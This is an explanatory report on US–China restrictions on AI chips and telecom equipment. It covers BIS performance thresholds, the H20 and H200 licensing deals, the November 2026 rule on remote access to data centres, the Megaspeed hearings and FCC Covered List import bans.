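# Export controls and import restrictions on chips and cyber systems in US–China technology competition

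## What the contested hardware does and who controls it

The United States and China restrict trade with each other in communications equipment and in the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Washington limits which advanced chips China may buy and which Chinese routers, drones and telecom products Americans may import. Beijing blocks or discourages purchases of some American chips and security software, and has at times held back minerals that chipmakers need. Both governments cite national security. Two companies come up repeatedly: Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market in AI chips, and Huawei, a Chinese firm that makes telecom equipment and a competing line of AI chips called Ascend.

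An export control is a government rule that forbids sending goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. An import restriction is any measure that keeps a foreign product out of a market, whether a ban, a refused authorisation, a customs block, a procurement rule or official advice not to buy.

Export controls and import restrictions respond to different worries. A government controls exports when it fears what the buyer will do with a capable product. It restricts imports when it distrusts the product or its maker, or wants to leave room for its own industry. Evidence for one kind of measure is therefore usually not evidence for the other. For example, proof that an American chip helps the Chinese military would support an American export control, but it wouldn't show that the chip is used to spy on its owner.

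Nvidia's H20 chip has faced both US export controls and Chinese import restrictions. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after US rules barred sales of its better chips to them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Washington told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, then approved sales that August in return for 15% of the proceeds. Between those two decisions, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip's security, and by mid-August Beijing was urging Chinese firms to avoid it.

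Sales figures alone cannot show whether a chip failed to reach a Chinese data centre because of an American control, a Chinese refusal or its maker's own caution. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company no longer shipped licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20, to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the third quarter. Kress did not explain why the shipments were ending.

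### What an accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. To process a sentence, a computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights, adds up the products and repeats this through many layers. The sums within a layer do not depend on one another, so thousands of small arithmetic units can compute them at once. An ordinary central processor has far fewer units, each much more versatile. Many accelerators are still called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they descend from chips that used the same kind of parallelism to draw images.

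Running a finished model is called inference. Training it, which means adjusting its weights repeatedly until the outputs improve, takes far more arithmetic in a single run. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government proposed in January 2025 to control the weights of certain models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 7,900 years, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Thirty thousand chips would need a little over three months, if they could work as a single machine.

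Fast chips need fast networking, because a chip does no useful work while it waits for data. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The weights alone would fill 25 chips, and training generates other numbers that also need memory. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which must pass intermediate results to one another within every layer. They also give different batches of data to different groups of chips, and those groups must pool their corrections to the weights at each step.

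### Two kinds of network

Nvidia connects the accelerators inside a server with a direct link called NVLink. Data travels between servers through network adapters and switches, which are boxes that forward data from one cable to another. The data centre's operator owns all this equipment, the distances are short, and many of the machines may be working on the same job, so speed is the priority.

Nvidia has redesigned products around American limits on link speed. After the US controls of October 2022, it made the A800 for China, a version of its A100 chip with the link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service. Where the link is the bottleneck, a transfer takes 50% longer on the A800, so a cluster trains more slowly even if its arithmetic units are as good as before.

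Regulators judge routers and telecom equipment mainly by who made them and where, and rarely object to their speed. A home router connects a household's phones and computers to the internet, mobile base stations connect handsets to an operator's network, and larger routers pass traffic between networks with different owners. The electronics may resemble those of a data-centre switch, but this equipment carries the traffic of people who did not choose it and cannot inspect it. Someone who controls it might watch that traffic or cut it off.

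Roughly speaking, American rules restrict accelerators based on their performance and network equipment based on whether its maker is trusted. China's complaint about the H20 doesn't fit this division, because Beijing is treating an accelerator much as Washington treats a Huawei router, as a device its maker might still be able to access after it is sold.

### From design to data centre

A government can interfere with an accelerator at nearly every stage of its production, whether by blocking trade in the finished chip or by preventing a rival from making an equivalent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most export controls on chips, has said its 2022 and 2023 rules target China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them.

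Nvidia's engineers designed the H20 by reducing the number of cores in the H100 and tuning the result for inference. Like other chip designers, they depend on electronic design automation (EDA), software that turns a description of a chip's logic into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for errors. Chinese designers need such software too, and American firms supply much of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS told those firms in May 2025 that they needed licences to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. Washington traded this control away within weeks, which suggests that the controls are not purely security measures.

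Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its chip layouts to TSMC in Taiwan, which is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds up the circuit in many layers on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines to print patterns with light and other machines to deposit and etch material. Few companies can make the most advanced of these machines, and most of them are American, Japanese or Dutch, so the machines are an obvious target for export controls. Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls with its own. Under its foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the American rules of December 2024, even a single American chip in the plant where a foreign tool was made can bring that tool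 under US jurisdiction.

The foundry is another checkpoint. Huawei had used other design firms as go-betweens to get Ascend chips made at TSMC, so a foundry cannot just trust the name on the order. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless their designer has approved or authorised status, or the foundry rebuts the presumption in a permitted way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that BIS narrowed the permitted ways to rebut the presumption in November 2026.

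An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. A packaging plant mounts the memory and processor on a common base. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to this memory. Rhodium Group pointed out at the time that Huawei's Ascend 910B used Samsung memory of a grade that no Chinese producer could yet make. Manufacturers can also use packaging to get around the rules, by grouping several older chips in one package to make up for the lack of a newer one.

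Contract manufacturers then build the accelerators into servers, together with ordinary processors, network adapters and cooling. The October 2022 controls cover computers that contain controlled chips as well as the chips themselves, according to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Under guidance of 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips even if its data centre is in another country.

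The last stage is the data centre, where a customer can use a chip without possessing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule changed that for large amounts of computing provided to Chinese companies. It can apply even to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

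China's opportunities to intervene are mostly at the two ends of this chain. It can withhold gallium, germanium or rare earths before production begins, and it can block finished chips at the border or tell its companies not to order them.

### Who holds the powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which let it require a licence based on the item, destination, recipient or use. It also decides how strictly to judge applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. But the body that issues a rule may not be the one that wanted it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as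 written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of a split within the government.

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign companies and other parties that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. The restrictions apply only to the parties named, which leaves gaps. Huawei, for example, sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, BIS never listed Honor, and Honor resumed buying American technology. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this kind of gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule within weeks as part of a trade truce in which China suspended the rare-earth controls it had announced in October (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension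 of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). The suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

The main American body on the import side is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before anyone may import or sell them. It keeps a Covered List of equipment for which it may not grant new authorisations, on security grounds. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) traces how this list grew from the products of named companies, such as Huawei, to whole classes of foreign-made goods. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told reporters that it acts on other agencies' security determinations (Neenan, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*, 2026).

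In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews products and suppliers for cybersecurity risks and can summon a company to explain itself. The Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of controlled minerals and investigates imports it suspects are unfairly cheap, as it did with American analog chips in September 2025. It also speaks for Beijing in these disputes. In November 2026 it threatened countermeasures against the latest American curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Customs officers inspect goods at the border and can hold shipments. A separate competition regulator attached conditions to Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment, and announced in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken them.

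BIS and the FCC publish the legal text of their rules, so anyone can check it. China publishes some measures, but much of its pressure on buyers comes as unpublished advice, which outsiders know about mainly through press reports. Claims about what Beijing has forbidden therefore usually deserve somewhat less confidence than claims about US rules.

### Turning points, 2018 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
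|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind BIS's chip controls | WilmerHale |
| May 2020 | BIS extends its controls to chips made abroad for Huawei with US technology | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2022 | BIS controls advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS widens the chip controls to catch Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Congressional Research Service |
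| December 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more companies | Rhodium Group |
| July 2025 | China's CAC summons Nvidia over chip security | Congressional Research Service |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales to China, with 15% of proceeds for the US government | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2025 | Washington suspends the Affiliates Rule; Beijing suspends new rare-earth controls | Squire Patton Boggs |
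| December 2025 | The FCC starts to add whole classes of foreign-made products to the Covered List | The Legal 500 |
| January 2026 | BIS moves certain chip exports to China to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2026 | FCC limits on components from Covered List companies take effect | The Legal 500 |
| November 2026 | BIS's remote-access rule takes effect | Morrison Foerster |

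## What counts as exporting a chip

BIS controls chips through the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of goods that may need a licence to leave the United States. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them. Since October 2023, a chip's classification under 3A090 has depended on its speed and its speed per square millimetre of silicon. Defining what counts as exporting a chip is harder than identifying which chips the rules cover, because a customer in Shenzhen can remotely use a chip in Malaysia.

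### Speed and density

The measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Datasheets count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the number of bits.

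The bit length matters because chips run faster on shorter numbers. An accelerator that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers often performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 16,000. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Datasheets also list a doubled speed for "sparse" tables, in which half the entries are zeros that the chip can skip, but BIS uses the ordinary "dense" speed.

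Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts, which means roughly the 16-nanometre generation of manufacturing and everything since. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) combined the two measures like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
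| 4,800 or more | Any | Controlled, upper tier |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Controlled, upper tier |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Controlled, lower tier |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Controlled, lower tier |
| Any other combination | | Outside the entry |

A seller needed a licence to send an upper-tier chip to China, and BIS's default was to refuse. For the lower tier, the seller could notify BIS in advance and ship if BIS raised no objection. The entry excludes chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, unless their TPP reaches 4,800, so it does not cover most gaming cards.

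### Why BIS stopped counting link speed

The October 2022 controls used a different pair of tests. They covered a chip if it reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Including link speed was reasonable because training depends heavily on fast links, but a chip had to meet both tests, so its maker could avoid the controls by keeping it below either threshold. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 4,992. The A800 matched that performance but had a slower link, so the controls did not cover it. Nvidia then made a version of the H100 with a slower link, the H800, which let Chinese customers lawfully buy a chip with more than three times the TPP threshold.

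A slower link between chips also slows their work less than proportionally. Engineers can have chips send one set of results while they compute the next, or divide a model so that the chips communicate less often. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Link speed would make little difference to a customer running a model small enough to fit on one chip.

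In 2023, BIS dropped the link test and made a TPP of 4,800 enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls. The Congressional Research Service describes the change as closing a gap that Nvidia's chips for China had opened.

The density test keeps chipmakers from avoiding the TPP limit simply by making smaller chips. If Nvidia shrank the H100 to 30% of its size without making it any less efficient, the smaller chip would have a TPP of about 4,750, just under the limit, and a buyer could order three or four to match one H100. But its density would be the same as the H100's, far above 5.92, so the rule would still cover it. A chipmaker can pass the density test only by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, which costs more to make. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 face no density test, and ten chips just under that limit would roughly equal an H100, but the customer would have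 to house, power and connect all ten. The 2023 limits therefore make large amounts of computing expensive for Chinese buyers rather than impossible to get.

### The H100 and the H20 on the same scale

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989.5 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 15,832, the figure in a National Law Review commentary (2026). Dividing the TPP by the 814-square-millimetre area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit, gives a performance density of about 19.4. Both results are more than three times their upper-tier thresholds.

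The H20 performs about 148 trillion such operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 line. Its die is the size of the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 line for a chip of this speed. If Nvidia had put the same circuits on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the H20 would have fallen into the lower tier. Nvidia needed a big chip that did little arithmetic for its size, so it took the H100 design and used about 15% of its arithmetic capacity.

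Although Nvidia weakened the H20 to satisfy the rule, the chip has larger and faster memory than the H100. It holds 96 gigabytes and reads them at 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 80 gigabytes and 3,350 a second for the H100. When a language model generates a reply, the chip must read the model's weights once for each word or fragment of a word, and for a single user this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With 70 gigabytes of weights, each pass would take about 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because it can then use each weight many times per reading, and it is much faster in training.

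The main weakness of the 2023 formula is that it measures only arithmetic, although memory speed has become a large part of what makes an accelerator useful. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it left the formula unchanged and told Nvidia directly that the company needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. An exporter who had checked only the published formula would have concluded that no licence was necessary.

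### Permission at a price

The 15% share that Washington took when it let H20 sales resume also applied to the MI308, an accelerator from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports. It allows user fees, but the statute on export licensing forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering or issuing a licence. Some former officials also worried that Washington was now taking money for decisions it had always told Beijing were not for sale.

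In December 2025 President Trump then said that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both have a TPP of 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the threshold above which BIS had been refusing licenses by default.

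The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect in January 2026 without changing any of the thresholds in the table. The H200 is still a controlled chip, but BIS now judges applications to sell it differently. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second are eligible for case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit existing products. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well above it. The second limit at least shows that BIS had started counting memory speed.

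An applicant must also meet conditions in the Federal Register. It must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity they need. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its users to keep prohibited parties from accessing the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to confirm their performance and security, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

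The volume cap is looser for a popular chip and tighter for an ageing one, because American customers who move to newer products stop adding to the US total that sets the limit. Reuters reported in November 2026 that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. Under the cap, shipping that many would require at least 1.2 million H200s to have gone to American users.

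### How an import tariff taxed an export

A tariff is a charge on goods entering a country, but the H200s were going from a factory in Taiwan to China. To collect the 25%, the US government had the chips travel through the United States, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The testing condition provided a reason to bring them into the country. On a shipment declared at $100 million, the importer would pay customs $25 million when the chips arrived. The laboratory would then test them, and Nvidia would ship them to China under its licence.

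This detour makes little commercial sense, and the most likely explanation for it is the constitutional problem with the H20 payment. The Constitution lets the government tax imports, so charging a duty when the chips arrive in the United States could give the government a share of a sale to China without formally taxing an export. The arrangement also depends on customs keeping the money, since American law normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer re-exports. A challenger could still argue that a duty on chips only passing through to China is in effect an export tax. That argument seems fairly strong economically, though a court might consider only the duty's legal form.

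A 25% charge is also an odd security measure, because it doesn't change whether the H200 is safe to sell to a vetted Chinese company. The testing and screening conditions at least address where the chips go and who uses them.

American permission did not lead to lasting trade. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in its third quarter covered the whole Hopper family, as Financial Express notes, although some reports attributed it all to the H200. If all those chips had been shipped through the United States and taxed at their full sale price, customs would have collected about $600 million. On 17 November, Kress announced that the shipments had stopped and said that Nvidia had left them out of its forecast. By then, Beijing had been withholding approval for large-scale imports.

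### Renting the chip instead

The January conditions already controlled use over a network, but only for chips that BIS had licensed for sale in China. A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country, and the word "export" was hard to apply to that. An export ordinarily means something that crosses a border, and BIS long used the word that way too. The Export Administration Regulations also cover re-exports, in which a controlled item moves from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which it gets a new user or use without leaving the country it is in.

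Renting involves none of these movements. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that rented computing fell outside the rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software, advising that a company exported nothing if it let foreigners use a program on its American server but not download it.

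That advice dates from a time when few people thought of rented computing as a strategic good. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced American chips after BIS restricted sales to China, according to the National Law Review commentary. The commentary suggests that some of those chips went on to China illegally, but that buyers had little reason to take that risk when renting appeared to be lawful. For training a model, renting chips is nearly as good as owning them. A company that rents 10,000 accelerators for three months ends up with the same weights as one that owns them. But it doesn't keep the hardware, which it could have used afterwards for other work and which no cloud provider or foreign government could have switched off.

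The Biden administration tried to deal with this worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partner countries faced almost no limits. China, Russia and other adversaries faced a presumption that export licences would be refused. Most other countries had caps on the computing power each could import and a scheme for approving individual data centres in advance. The rule also restricted Chinese access to computing through third parties, and exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It remained in the regulations for the next eighteen months but was not applied.

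### The rule of November 2026

BIS's replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. It formally repeals most of the earlier rule, including the three groups of countries and the control on model weights, and replaces them with a narrower control on data centres that serve Chinese customers.

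A company now needs a licence to supply controlled chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the controlled chips involved. According to the National Law Review commentary, 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 racks.

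An installation of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% of peak speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The old Diffusion Rule let companies export 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence, over twice the new threshold. TPP is a rate and doesn't count hours of use, so on its face the threshold would treat a customer that has 800 H100s for a week the same as one that has them for a year. Only chips within the control entries count toward the total, so a data centre full of H20s might add nothing to it.

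A data-centre company can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because BIS adds up capacity across sites that are linked, even if only digitally, in a way that lets them work as a single pool. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend things to users, such as software that picks the next video in an app or the next product in an online shop. The exporter must report these systems to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, so a Chinese shopping platform could rent chips to sort its listings but not to write them.

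### Who has to check whom

The licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, so the supplier's main task is to find out who the customers are. Under American export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew.

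Suppose an American server company sells to an operator in Johor, Malaysia, whose largest tenant is a firm registered in Singapore. The server company has to find out whether that firm has a parent in Beijing. It may also have to find out whether a permitted customer is using the computing to train models for a Chinese company, because BIS counts that too. The server company is unlikely to discover this by itself, so it will mostly depend on what the operator and its tenants are willing to put in writing.

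The rule also covers chips that are already installed. It treats a change to a restricted use as an in-country transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone who has the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and that American-owned data centres abroad get no exception. Operators that were already providing "significant" computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

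A chip in a Virginia data centre hasn't been exported, and BIS wrote the new control for foreign data centres, so the control doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents computing in the United States. This is a strange result for a rule about Chinese access to American computing. The usual defence is that Washington can watch and regulate American facilities directly, but that takes separate legislation. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act in June 2026 that would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

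### Five countries and the Emirates

The rule's second control depends on the destination, whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. Exporters now need a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there high. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will judge applications individually, based partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American enforcement. BIS may add more countries to the list.

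Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the destination licence requirement if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of what it shipped, how much and to whom. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a destination licence, but a Malaysian competitor there would need one. This makes some sense if the concern is diversion, since American companies are easier to investigate and punish. It also gives American cloud companies a considerable commercial advantage, and a Malaysian official could reasonably ask whether that mattered more than preventing diversion.

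BIS has separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. Exporters also need a licence to send controlled chips there, but BIS exempts transactions in which every party, including any American one, is on a list of preapproved entities.

The same rule tightens the obligations on chip designers and factories. For the data-centre business, the effect depends on how many of the region's customers are Chinese, and estimates of that differ widely. Jefferies, an investment bank, thought the new controls might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Kress said other customers were waiting for the chips and total revenue would not be hurt. Both could be right, if Nvidia can sell other customers everything that Chinese tenants would have used. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according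 to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

### Was renting already covered?

The BIS rule of October 2023 required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS claims that these words always covered chips delivered to a Chinese company and also applied when a Chinese company was the real purchaser, or the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre. BIS defines primary use as more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves.

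The two controls cover different arrangements. A data centre with 100 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, is far below the new rule's threshold of 12 million TPP but violates the 2023 rule as BIS now reads it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 1,000 of them to Chinese companies passes the 2023 rule's one-half test but needs a licence under the new rule.

The wording gives BIS a respectable argument, because "for" is broader than "to". If a Malaysian company builds a data centre with a single Chinese tenant in mind, it is reasonable to say that it bought the chips for that tenant. The guidance of May 2026 had also stressed the reach of the 2023 requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that it did so only to settle a doubt about foreign subsidiaries left by the abandonment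 of the Diffusion Rule.

The history supports BIS much less. BIS had told the public twice that computing services fell outside its rules, and the 2023 text did not mention rented computing. The Diffusion Rule then added restrictions on this kind of access, and when the Trump administration dropped it, companies could reasonably conclude that the restrictions had gone too. Under the May 2026 guidance, bona fide data-centre operators whose activities were otherwise lawful also did not have to stop operating. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", which is fairly strong language for a client alert. If BIS tried to punish a company for a 2024 rental arrangement, the company would have a good case that it lacked fair warning.

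WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to issue all of the new rule, but some parts could be valid even if others are not. The control on supplying chips to a data centre looks easiest to defend, because it regulates shipments by their intended use, as BIS has long done with items that might end up in weapons programmes. BIS's definitions also give some support for treating a change in use as an in-country transfer, though it is odd to say that a chip has been transferred when the same operator still owns it and only the tenant is new. The 90-day deadline is the weakest part. It requires operators to get a licence to continue a service, but WilmerHale observes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition they would otherwise be breaking.

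BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate access to controlled chips through cloud services as it regulates shipments. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. Opponents of the November rule can ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the authority. BIS could answer that an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it already has, especially one that companies are likely to challenge in court. Still, its support for the bill makes its claim of long-standing authority harder to believe.

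Nvidia was preparing for the bill before the rule appeared. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia warned customers they could face legal action if Chinese companies used their chips through overseas data centres, and indicated that it would not sell to anyone who rented more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. BIS uses the same fraction in its reading of the 2023 rule.

The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that in early December several lawmakers wanted to attach the bill, along with others on chip exports, to the annual defence legislation. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger say in decisions like the one to allow H200 sales. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate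 to lock in export controls* argues that Republican leaders have reason to act before then, since Democrats will control both chambers.

### Megaspeed

Much of the current pressure in Congress comes from the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about those sales and about the smuggling of chips into China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his opening statement, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited "troubling reports" that advanced chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He said the committee was starting to gather facts and would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. His remarks opened an investigation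 and were not a finding against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

Two days earlier, Huang had answered questions under oath from House committees behind closed doors. Accounts of what he conceded differ. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China but did not specifically say he believed Nvidia's were among them, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The Business Times reports that he made a concession about Nvidia's own chips. The committees plan to release a transcript, which should settle this. Huang maintains that Nvidia obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions*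 (2026) reports that the House intelligence committee has asked him to testify again in a classified session on 9 December.

Scott's statement did not distinguish between two kinds of conduct that the law treats differently. If someone moved Megaspeed's chips into China without a licence, that was an illegal export under any reading of the rules since 2022, and the remaining question would be who knew. If the chips stayed in South-East Asia and Chinese companies rented them, the legality depends on whether those companies used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and on whether a court accepts BIS's account of what its 2023 rule has always meant.

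## US bans on importing network and computing equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) originally required authorisation for electronic devices to stop them interfering with one another's radio signals. Because almost anything with a circuit emits radio energy, the requirement also gives the FCC power over nearly all network equipment entering the country. The US government has made the requirement its main tool for keeping out Chinese telecom equipment, but it has done little to block imports of AI chips. Even its 25% import duty on H200s bound for China raised revenue without blocking the chips' entry.

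### How a refused authorisation becomes an import ban

On Friday 20 March 2026, the FCC received a finding from a group of executive agencies that routers produced abroad posed an unacceptable risk to national security. By Monday, the FCC had added them to its Covered List. Every applicant for an authorisation must certify that its product is not on the list (FCC, 2026), so the maker of a new foreign router cannot get one. Without an authorisation, nobody may import, market or sell the router.

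The FCC must base a listing solely on one of four kinds of determination, according to the Nebraska Broadband Office's *Federal Communications Commission Covered List*. These come from an interagency security body, a national security agency, the Commerce Department, or Congress through a procurement law called Section 889. Once the FCC has a determination, it must act on it. The statute also requires that the equipment have certain capabilities, such as routing users' data or allowing someone to disrupt a network remotely, or otherwise pose an unacceptable risk.

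A listing is hard to contest on the evidence because the FCC imposes the ban without weighing it, and the agencies that did weigh it for routers published a four-page explanation. Companies that sue tend to challenge the FCC's legal authority instead.

### Section 889 and the Commerce Department's powers

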